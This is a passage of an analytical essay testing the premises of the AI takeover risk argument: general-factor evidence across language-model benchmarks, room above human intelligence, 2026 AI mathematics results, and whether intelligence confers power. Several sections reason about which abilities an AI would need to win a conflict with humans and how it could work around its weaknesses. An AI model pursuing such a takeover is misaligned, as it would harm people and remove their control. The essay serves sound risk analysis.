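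*AGC-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in creative work, with one factor accounting for 81.5% of the variation among 83 models across six creative domains. Dropping the storytelling tests barely changed the figure. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that the first factor accounted for almost 70% of the variation. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found 66% and compared it with the 40 to 50% usual in human samples. They declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence because they would expect that to show up in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

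| Study, newest first | Models | Tests | Share of variation on the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | 66% |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the regularity to build a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the index when it combined 39 benchmarks. One number per model predicted the individual benchmark scores well, and the first component accounted for about half the variation in the raw data. Epoch AI also reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, as between benchmarks from the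 same category.

Zhu tested how much a single number misses by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks designed to resemble paid work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was statistically solid with the methods that predicted best, but with another family of methods the average did better than the three factors. So there is a small amount of structure beyond the general factor.

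Epoch AI found a second component that was borderline significant. Models with high scores on it were good at agentic tasks (carrying out many-step work on a computer) and relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Krakauer makes a stronger claim, that models are becoming more specialised underneath the general factor. After removing the first component from five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this result follows from the arithmetic of removing the component. The five benchmarks count almost equally in it, so what is left of a model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark must be offset by negative remainders on others. If the remainders vary by similar amounts across benchmarks, their average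 correlation must be near −1/4 whatever the models are like. Krakauer also reports that the first component's share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024. The second figure comes from four models, and Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 does not appear to show the general factor declining.

A ranking's broad shape is much more reliable than its fine detail. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks and re-ranked them by the general factor after correcting for several sources of noise. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. We would expect this from Alexander's comparison, where it is clear how Tyson ranks against the grandmother but not against Schwarzenegger.

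Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. According to Zhu, earlier studies found anywhere from one to eight, depending partly on the rule for deciding which factors are real. The *ADELE technical blog* adds that the number means little unless the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set of tests for humans, and AI may need a different one.

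### Whether similar training explains the correlation

The correlation could have more ordinary explanations than a general capacity. Krakauer lists several: companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, newer models are better than older ones at everything, and developers aim for high scores on well-known benchmarks.

Researchers can check the second explanation by fitting a trend of scores against release dates and testing whether models that beat the trend on one benchmark also beat it on others, which they do. In Krakauer's data, all ten correlations stayed positive, and the first component's share fell only from 90% to 77%. Zhu used a related measure, the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, and found that it fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimated fall is very rough, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 percentage points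 to a fall of 33.

Model size also explains a good deal. Hardy and colleagues found that their general factor rose steadily with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while most of the abilities specific to one benchmark hardly did. Broad factual knowledge was the exception, and kept improving with size even after they allowed for the general factor. Zhu reports that when Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the expected effect of size from every score, the average correlation dropped from 0.64 to 0.48. This fits the suggestion that computation is AI's nearest equivalent to g, though computation clearly doesn't explain all of the correlation.

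The risk argument is about how later and larger models compare with earlier and smaller ones, so removing the effects of date and size would remove the pattern it relies on, which is that newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. A buyer choosing between two models from the same month should still want those effects removed.

Shared training data is harder to rule out because every model in these samples learned from similar text, which leaves no comparison group. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and the scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers fund work on all of them. Epoch AI took the "Claudiness" component as slight evidence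 for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced maths. A better test would be an uncontaminated benchmark of something very unusual, but outsiders can't tell what would be unusual for the models because they don't know what the models saw in training.

The difference matters for forecasts about dangerous abilities. In the deep world, a system could become very good at something nobody trained it to do because it became good at everything, while in the contingent world untrained abilities would lag. Customers pay for some of the abilities an AI would need in a conflict with humans, such as programming, long-term planning and persuasion, so those would improve in either world. Few customers want an AI that can keep a large conspiracy secret, so that ability would lag in the contingent world.

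### Uneven abilities and the pluralist objection

All of these correlations come from comparing language models with each other, so they provide little evidence about where humans belong on the same scale. Humans and models have very different strengths. Most people do well on simple abstract puzzles and badly on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single score can rank those people and models correctly on both kinds of test.

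In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) measured this unevenness with a framework from human psychology that divides intelligence into ten domains. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% relative to a well-educated adult. They described the profile as "jagged" because the models did well in domains that rely on knowledge but had critical deficits in others, especially in storing long-term memories. Both models are now old. The profile is more informative than the total score, which depends on how each domain is weighted.

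Humans and machines can struggle with different things even within one ability, such as working memory, and a single score for that ability would hide the difference. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed a general factor among 156 models and then gave ten models and small groups of people some classic psychological tests. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves, so the hard part for them was remembering. The models always had the record, but several still scored near zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers also gave it the picture's contents as text. On tests entirely in text, the best models matched or beat the human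 group.

Critics of the single-scale premise think such cases are typical. Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. He gave the example of a squirrel, which can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, something no person could do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They accept a goal-based definition much like Legg and Hutter's, and conclude from it that general intelligence varies by degree along an enormous number of dimensions, and that any weighting of them is arbitrary.

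They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes hardly any human would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They argue that a bizarre failure does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. They also argue, as Legg and Hutter did, that a high IQ score does not show that a machine has broad abilities.

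Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a linear scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. Abilities correlate strongly among language models, which counts against part of their view. Their point applies much better to comparisons between AI and people, where there is little evidence for a common factor.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disputes in AI research to two views of intelligence that researchers rarely state. Realists hold that intelligence is one universal capacity that science can discover, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that it is many capacities, each specific to a context, with no common measure. So when larger models improve on many benchmarks at once, a realist sees progress toward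 general intelligence, while a pluralist sees developers succeeding at the benchmarks they chose.

One of their examples is the desert ant, which tracks the distance and direction it has walked and uses them to work out the way home. This suits a landscape without features, but in a forest full of obstacles, an animal that uses landmarks would do far better. Realists can answer that both animals approximate a solution to the same problem, finding a path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that it is the same problem only to an outside observer.

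People could argue for a long time about whether intelligence is one quantity, but the risk argument doesn't depend on the answer. Ants and forest animals can each be the best in their own surroundings because they live in different places. But AI and humans would compete over the same power stations, computers and governments, so it makes sense to ask which of them would get more done there.

Oldenburg and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that other properties, such as danger to other agents, would then be more useful. A pluralist can therefore make the risk argument in terms of danger, without using the word "intelligence". Oldenburg and colleagues associate realism with worries about superintelligence,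 and pluralism with worries about harm in particular domains, such as misinformation. That may describe the two camps fairly well, but a pluralist could still expect machines to outdo people in every domain that matters.

### Whether general intelligence is possible at all

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) go further and deny that even human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution tuned people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and that people think their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They say Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because any good chess program is much better.

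Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right about that fraction, but it is little reason to worry less about AI. If humans came to dominate the planet with specialised minds, a machine would not need a general one to do the same. Their own goal for the field, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", is a system that can *learn* to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. Such a system would be broad enough for the risk argument. Others have reached the opposite conclusion about the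 word "general", though neither conclusion changes what any system can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who think that some AI systems already qualify by reasonable standards.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation in 1997. To illustrate the idea, suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary string and has to predict the third. Of the eight possible strings, two begin with each pair of digits, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so every prediction rule is right on exactly four of the eight. Wolpert and Macready similarly proved that no method of searching for the best solution beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, with each problem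 counted equally.

The important condition is that all problems count equally. Almost all long strings of digits have no pattern, so an average over all of them is mostly an average over noise. The real world has a lot of structure. Objects stay where they were a second ago, nearby places have similar weather, and a method that worked yesterday usually works today. A learner that expects such regularities beats random guessing here and does worse only in imaginary worlds that lack them. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't meet the condition either, because it gives simple environments more weight.

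The theorems apply to brains as much as to computers. Averaged over every possible problem, a human does no better than a worm, but we can't infer from this how humans compare with worms on Earth, or how machines compare with humans.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a more practical version of the point, which is that a system with limited resources can do better at one task if it doesn't have to spread them over many. That is plausible when the budget is fixed and the tasks are unrelated. It matters less the more the tasks have in common, since what a model learns from programming might also help it with planning. They also compare a specialist machine with a generalist machine, whereas the risk argument is about how machines compare with people.

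### What the risk argument needs

Superintelligence, defined as greatly exceeding the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. If a system is better than people at *every* task in some set, it ranks higher however we weight those tasks. The ranking of the two agents in the toy case changed only because each was better at one of the games.

The risk argument requires even less than the definition does. It requires only that an AI be broadly better than humans at the tasks that would decide a struggle for control, which probably include research, breaking into computers, persuasion, planning and organising production. Such an AI could still be worse than a squirrel at remembering acorns and worse than a toddler at recognising poodles. Alexander points out that humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way either.

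The argument for AI risk therefore doesn't need a perfect ranking of minds, and critics who show that none exists haven't refuted it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect humans to keep some advantages over machines as long as the two have different architectures. They may well be right, and it would matter a lot if one of those advantages proved decisive, but their claim gives no reason to think that one will.

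Proponents make the opposite mistake when they treat a single score as a measure of everything. A high score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is good evidence that a model will do well on similar benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about abilities that no benchmark covers. The ranking of models is also more meaningful than the size of the gaps between their scores. Epoch AI chose the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and intends equal steps to be equally impressive. But as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, the intervals come from modelling assumptions, just as a step from an IQ of 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. Extrapolating these scores therefore can't show when AI will be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees.

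How much a weakness matters depends on whether a plan can succeed without the weak ability. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and a system has a 99% chance at nine of them and a 10% chance at the tenth. The whole plan works only about 9% of the time, however capable the system is on average. If the system can use a tool or pay a person to do the tenth step, most of the weakness disappears, much as GPT-5's trouble with the boxes nearly vanished once it had the same information as text. So a critic who relies on jagged abilities should name a weakness in an ability the system would need to gain control, and explain why neither further training nor outside help would remove it. A proponent has to argue that no such weakness will remain, and needs more than a high average score to show this.

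## Testing whether there is much room above human intelligence

The headroom premise is that intelligence far above the human level is possible and useful. Bostrom distinguishes three forms it could take, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. The evidence for the three differs a lot, so it makes sense to be confident of one and doubtful about another.

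### Why humans are probably not at the top

Nothing in the history of the human brain suggests that it is as good as a mind can get, and this argument applies to all three forms. The birth canal, which MIRI cites, and the supply of energy both limited the brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which our ancestors had to get from food. A one-gigawatt power station produces fifty million times as much.

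Evolution has also had little time to adapt the brain to the work people now do with it. Yudkowsky points out in Read the Sequences' *My Childhood Role Model* that trillions of synapses have to fire for a person to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. In a passage collected by organism.earth, Bostrom concludes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". The reasoning is that a slightly duller ancestor would have started one first if it could have.

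This last step is weaker than it looks, because *Homo sapiens* lived for roughly 300,000 years before anyone built a city. Brains can't have been the only thing missing, and the people who finally built cities may have been well above the minimum intelligence needed. The constraints on birth, energy and time are still good reasons to think that better minds are possible, but we can't infer from them how much better, since a constraint could have reduced the brain's potential by a tenth or by nearly all of it.

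### Speed

Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a processor that runs two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Signals in a computer can also travel about two million times faster than signals along a nerve fibre.

A neuron does more each time it fires than a transistor does each time it switches, so these ratios don't mean that an AI would think ten million times faster than a person. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares try to allow for this. They assume that a transistor switches a billion times a second, that a neuron fires a hundred times a second, and that a machine needs a thousand switches in sequence to do the work of one firing. The machine can then do the work of a million firings a second, which is still 10,000 times the neuron's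 rate. They offer this as a point about what physics permits. They acknowledge that scientists don't agree on how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron's "decision" to fire, but they would be surprised if it took a chain of well over a thousand switches.

Jacob Cannell, who runs a marketplace for computing power, has made the most detailed case on the other side. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. Cannell argues that once we add the energy needed to make signals reliable and move them along wires, the brain wastes very little. On this account, the brain is slow because a slow design suits 20 watts of power, and chip makers, who are running out of ways to shrink transistors, can't expect to beat its efficiency by many orders of magnitude.

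If Cannell is right that a machine must use as much energy per operation as a brain does, a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster needs 10,000 × 20 watts, or 200 kilowatts. A one-gigawatt power station could run 5,000 such machines. If chips are instead a thousand times less efficient than brains, the station could still run five.

The builders would have to spread such a machine out to keep it cool, so its signals would have to travel farther. A signal travelling at 120 metres a second crosses ten centimetres of brain in about 0.8 milliseconds. Light crosses a hundred-metre building in about a third of a microsecond, some 2,500 times quicker. A machine that constantly had to send messages from one end to the other might therefore fall short of the 10,000-fold speed-up, but it would still be far faster than a person.

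Cannell's argument therefore does little to weaken the headroom premise, because a machine that uses energy inefficiently can still be very capable if it has enough electricity. Cannell accepts that AI can surpass humans, and is mainly arguing against Yudkowsky's picture of self-improvement, in which an AI rapidly makes itself many orders of magnitude more efficient.

A better reason for caution about speed is that thinking is only part of most work. If a research project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for cells to grow or metal to cool, making the thinking 10,000 times faster makes the whole project just under ten times faster, because the waiting takes as long as before. The gain could be enormous in mathematics and programming, where the waiting is short, but quite small in drug development unless the AI also found a way to use fewer or quicker experiments.

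### Number of minds

Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account of how its AI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In the successful group, about 10,000 agents, each a running copy of a model, worked at the same time. They took 88 hours to reach a proposed solution and 17 more to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The first stage took 880,000 agent-hours, which equals 440 people working for a year if an agent-hour is worth a person's hour. It could be worth much more or much less. How much of the work was the agents' own is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI's effort drew on private sessions that he and a colleague had held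 with Codex, one of the company's AI tools.

Speeding up one mind helps more than adding other minds. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one person would. Groups have to divide up the task and share what they find, and some tasks can't be divided.

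One commenter on the guide went much further. By this commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much, so adding scientists achieved practically nothing. The commenter blamed poor organisation, since nobody can read more than a small fraction of what a large field produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, a physicist, gave the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiment, which led to a Nobel Prize, needed little more than a sheet on a base with a few wires attached. A few years later, a publishable result in the same area required stacking several flawless sheets without letting them touch in the wrong places, then destroying the base underneath. The physicist also doubted that science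 would continue at its present rate if we cut it back to its size in the 1700s.

The two explanations have different consequences for AI. Copies of one model might organise themselves much better than scientists do, because they can share memories and don't compete for jobs. But they would still have only the harder discoveries left to make. It would be surprising if ten thousand copies achieved ten thousand times as much as one, and the rough count of advances suggests the true multiple could be far lower.

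### Quality, and whether humans can already understand everything

Both forms of greater intelligence discussed so far extend abilities that human minds already have. The physicist David Deutsch holds that no other form is possible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can understand. If so, one mind can surpass another only in speed and memory, and technology can extend both for humans too.

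Deutsch's claim of universality is about what a person could do with unlimited time and notepaper. Somebody with a printout of a chess engine's program could play exactly as well as the engine by working through the instructions by hand. But at one instruction per second, a move that takes the engine a billion instructions would take the person about 32 years. So a person could be universal in Deutsch's sense and still lose every timed game against the engine.

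It is also hard to say which humans the claim covers. Many people could not work out quantum mechanics from the evidence, even with a very long life and a good library. If universality begins at some point within the human range, Deutsch's supporters need to say where. If it comes in degrees, a machine could have more of it than any person.

Deutsch may still be right that a human could eventually grasp any thought, but the risk argument does not require him to be wrong. A machine with a far larger working memory could consider a whole plan or proof at once while a person was still reading the first part. In a conflict, that would be an advantage even if the person would eventually have understood everything.

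### How long AI took to cross the human range

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for much room above human intelligence is a picture in *My Childhood Role Model*. It places mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein close together at the left of a long line that continues to the right, whereas most people imagine a scale with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. The village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts, so their designs are nearly identical. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the picture in 2006, he said that Einstein should be far off to the right.

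Yudkowsky's picture of intelligence as a line combines two claims: that the human range is narrow, and that the line extends far beyond it. His examples for the far end come mostly from science fiction, such as computers the size of Jupiter, and he admits that reasoning from them is a fallacy. The first claim is easier to test, because if it is true, AI should cross the human range quickly.

The dates for chess come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), those for Go from Katja Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and those for draughts from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*. AI Impacts also gives totals for the computer game StarCraft and for ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph.

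| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| English draughts | Beginner to better than any human | 33 to 38 years (to 1994) |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained human to trained human | 3 years |

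In board games, the human range was wide, measured by the years of engineering it took to cross. AlphaGo Zero went from novice to champion in three days, but only after decades of work on Go programs. This evidence is historical and comes from programs that were each built for one task. Language models have moved faster in mathematics. In 2020 GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong, and six years later AI was helping to prove theorems that no one had been able to prove.

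Grace explains the wide range of human intelligence by arguing that it is easier to damage a machine than to design one. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* says that breaking a random part will often make a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to build or that adding a random part would improve it. Harmful mutations could therefore make people differ greatly in ability even though their brains share a design. For this reason, AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the inference that because human brains are similar, human intelligence must span a narrow range that AI will cross very quickly.

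The human range also looks wider on some measures than on others. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. A commenter in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* reports that when an ability has a natural unit, such as the number of digits someone can repeat backwards, nearly all people often fall within a factor of two or three of each other.

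Scott Alexander, who had found Yudkowsky's picture convincing, tried to reconcile it with Grace's data in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He considered the possibility that Hofstadter was right and humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among humans are huge. If so, AI would need a long time to get from ordinary to brilliant human intelligence. But evolution would also have increased intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. A wide human range could therefore be evidence that there is much room above human intelligence.

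AI Impacts states that its page on the human range does not address how far above humans intelligence can go. The chess record does give some evidence on that, at least for chess. Players and programs have Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match. From 1957 to 2006 the best programs rose from about 800 to 2902, or 43 points a year. By 2020 the best program had reached 3558, a rise of 47 points a year since 2006. The early ratings are unreliable, but progress clearly did not slow down when programs passed the best humans. The highest human rating on record is 2882, and a gap of 676 points predicts that the program would take about 98% of the points. (Programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so this figure is approximate.)

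### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a much broader domain than chess, which is narrow and has fixed rules. In the autumn of 2026, AI produced mathematical results that no human had achieved.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how closely one can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. He found the proof with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. A day later, after several independent programs had checked the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

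Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge chose the line of attack, combining two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and found the right setting for applying them to the primes. Claude then began making suggestions that left him in awe, and near the end it "far outpaced" him. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, thinks in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI could not have produced the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician.

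People contributed less to some of the other results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of guided work and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture also needed little guidance. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. *The Quantum Insider* reported in November that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Humans had posed the problem and built the system, and experts then worked through the proof and understood it.

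In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The obvious methods take about *n*² steps, and computer scientists had widely assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. A companion result lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network.

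The 3SUM result shows that a discovery can go beyond everything humans had achieved and still give its owner almost no practical advantage. For a list of a billion numbers, *n*² divided by *n*^1.9992 is about 1.017, so the new method would save less than 2% of the steps, and any extra overhead would probably cancel that saving.

Together these results refute the view that AI could not surpass the best human work in a deep intellectual field. Forecasters were also surprised. Mowshowitz reports that the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was about 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July.

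They are weaker evidence for a superintelligence of quality. Torres cites a number theorist who noted that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, which suggests that breadth of knowledge contributed a lot to the result. Written out, the first version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly fourteen years to read at fifty pages a day. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The length was partly an accident of that version, so the proof may be less far beyond human understanding than it sounds. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records checks of a shortened proof from November 25, which has 76,000 lines. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide to the argument, though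 it still leaves thirteen steps unproved. Human understanding seems to be lagging behind the machine by months or years, as Deutsch would predict.

Yudkowsky took a view in advance on how far the results would carry over to other fields. In a written exchange with Richard Ngo in 2021, he said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but not so fine with one designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories could make. He called these different orders of problem and thought that only the second led to decisive power. In November 2026 he described the proof as the warning sign that people had most often named in advance, and he expected the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

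The two statements are compatible, but the earlier one limits what we can conclude from the proof. AI has demonstrated headroom in the kind of work where mistakes are easiest to find. A computer can check a proposed proof in full, so an AI can try millions of ideas and keep the ones that work. There is no comparable check for a nanomachine design or a plan for winning a war.

### Problems that are hard for any mind

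Some limits apply to every possible mind. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a superintelligence couldn't either. Other problems are solvable in principle but quickly become infeasible as they get larger. If the only way to open a lock is to try every setting of its on-off switches, each additional switch doubles the work. A computer a million times faster can handle just 20 more switches in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

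Proponents can reply that these limits usually concern exact answers to the worst cases. Delivery companies plan good routes every day even though nobody knows a fast way to find the best route in general. Some of the limits are also only conjectures, and experts have been wrong about such conjectures, as with 3SUM. The most important one, that P differs from NP (roughly, that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check), is still unproved. Humans also face the same limits, so a hard problem protects people from an AI only if the AI has to solve it to win.

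Chaotic systems set another kind of limit. In such a system, small errors in measurement grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If the forecaster measures today's weather a thousand times more accurately, the initial error is a thousand times smaller, and it takes about ten doublings to grow back to its old size (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Ten doublings take 20 days, so a thousandfold improvement in measurement buys about 20 more days of useful forecast. In general,

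$$\text{extra days} = 2 \times \log_2(\text{improvement in accuracy})$$

A millionfold improvement in the measurements therefore extends the forecast by about 40 days. To double that gain, the forecaster has to square the improvement. More intelligence doesn't help much here, since even a perfect model of the atmosphere would still start from imperfect measurements.

This objection is strong against stories in which a superintelligence foresees years of events in detail and arranges everything in advance, but weaker against an AI that keeps adjusting. A pilot can't predict the gusts an hour ahead but can still land where planned, because small corrections every second stop the errors from growing. Twenty extra days of warning could also be a considerable advantage over an opponent without them. Many useful things, such as bridges, vaccines and computer programs, work because their designers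 avoided or controlled chaotic behaviour.

### Reasoning badly from limits

Some proponents of headroom mistakenly infer that there is no limit because nobody knows of one. AI Impacts says only that it knows of no particular upper bound to chess performance. But chess has finitely many positions and its rules can force every game to end, so perfect play exists and no program can do better. AI reached the limit in draughts. Programs overtook the best humans in 1994, and in 2007 researchers solved the game, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. No amount of additional intelligence can beat a perfect player. Yudkowsky's line representing intelligence, with Einstein near its left end, has the same weakness, because he can draw it as long as he likes without any evidence about where the limit is.

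Critics more often make the mistake of inferring that a limit must be close because it exists. Physics limits the energy efficiency of computers and chaos limits forecasts, but neither implies that the limit is near human ability. Someone who argued in 2005 that chess champions must be close to perfect because perfect play exists would have been wrong by at least 650 Elo points.

A critic who claims that a limit is near needs evidence about the particular task. That evidence could be a proof, as in draughts, or signs that large increases in effort no longer bring better results. Top chess programs now draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, which suggests that chess may not have much room left for improvement. Nobody has comparable evidence for scientific research or for finding flaws in software. Persuasion may be more limited, because listeners can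 always stop listening.

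## Testing whether greater intelligence brings greater power

The power premise holds that a large advantage in intelligence brings a large advantage in power over the world. If "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals, the premise is nearly true by definition, but that definition has odd results. In an essay against conflating intelligence with power, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes offering it to someone, who asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world. By the same standard, Patel writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. The premise is informative only if "intelligence" means something narrower, such as skill at reasoning, research and planning, and then it takes evidence to establish whether that skill brings power.

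### The comparison with chimpanzees and gorillas

Most popular support for the premise comes from comparing humans with other apes. Chimpanzees and gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide about forests and hunting. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online post, calls the analogy "pretty compelling" before going on to question it. As an inference it has four steps:

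1. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees and gorillas.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. This intelligence is a property of individual brains, and a machine could exceed people in it by a similar margin.
4. Such a margin would give the machine control over people, as it gave people control over apes.

Only step 1 is an observation. Step 2 leaves out how long people took to gain that control. For nearly all of the existence of *Homo sapiens*, people had no control over the future of gorillas. Human brains changed little while human power grew most, so something besides brains must explain the growth. Chimpanzees are also cleverer than most of the animals around them, but they don't control the future of antelopes.

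Step 4 ignores differences between the two weaker parties, apes and people. Apes did not build humans, can't inspect human brains, and can't get one group of humans to guard them against another. People may be able to do the equivalent of all three with AI.

### Culture as the rival explanation

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich disputes steps 2 and 3. In *The Secret of Our Success*, he credits human dominance to "our collective brains", meaning the ability of groups to connect and learn from one another. Each generation inherits tools and techniques that no single person could have invented, and adds a little to them. In an article on Henrich's work, CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, illustrates this with Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition. Franklin and 128 officers and crew died after ice trapped their ships off King William Island. Inuit families had lived in the region for generations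 because they knew how to hunt seals through the ice and make warm enough clothing. Franklin's men were as intelligent as anyone, but they could not work out how to do these things in time.

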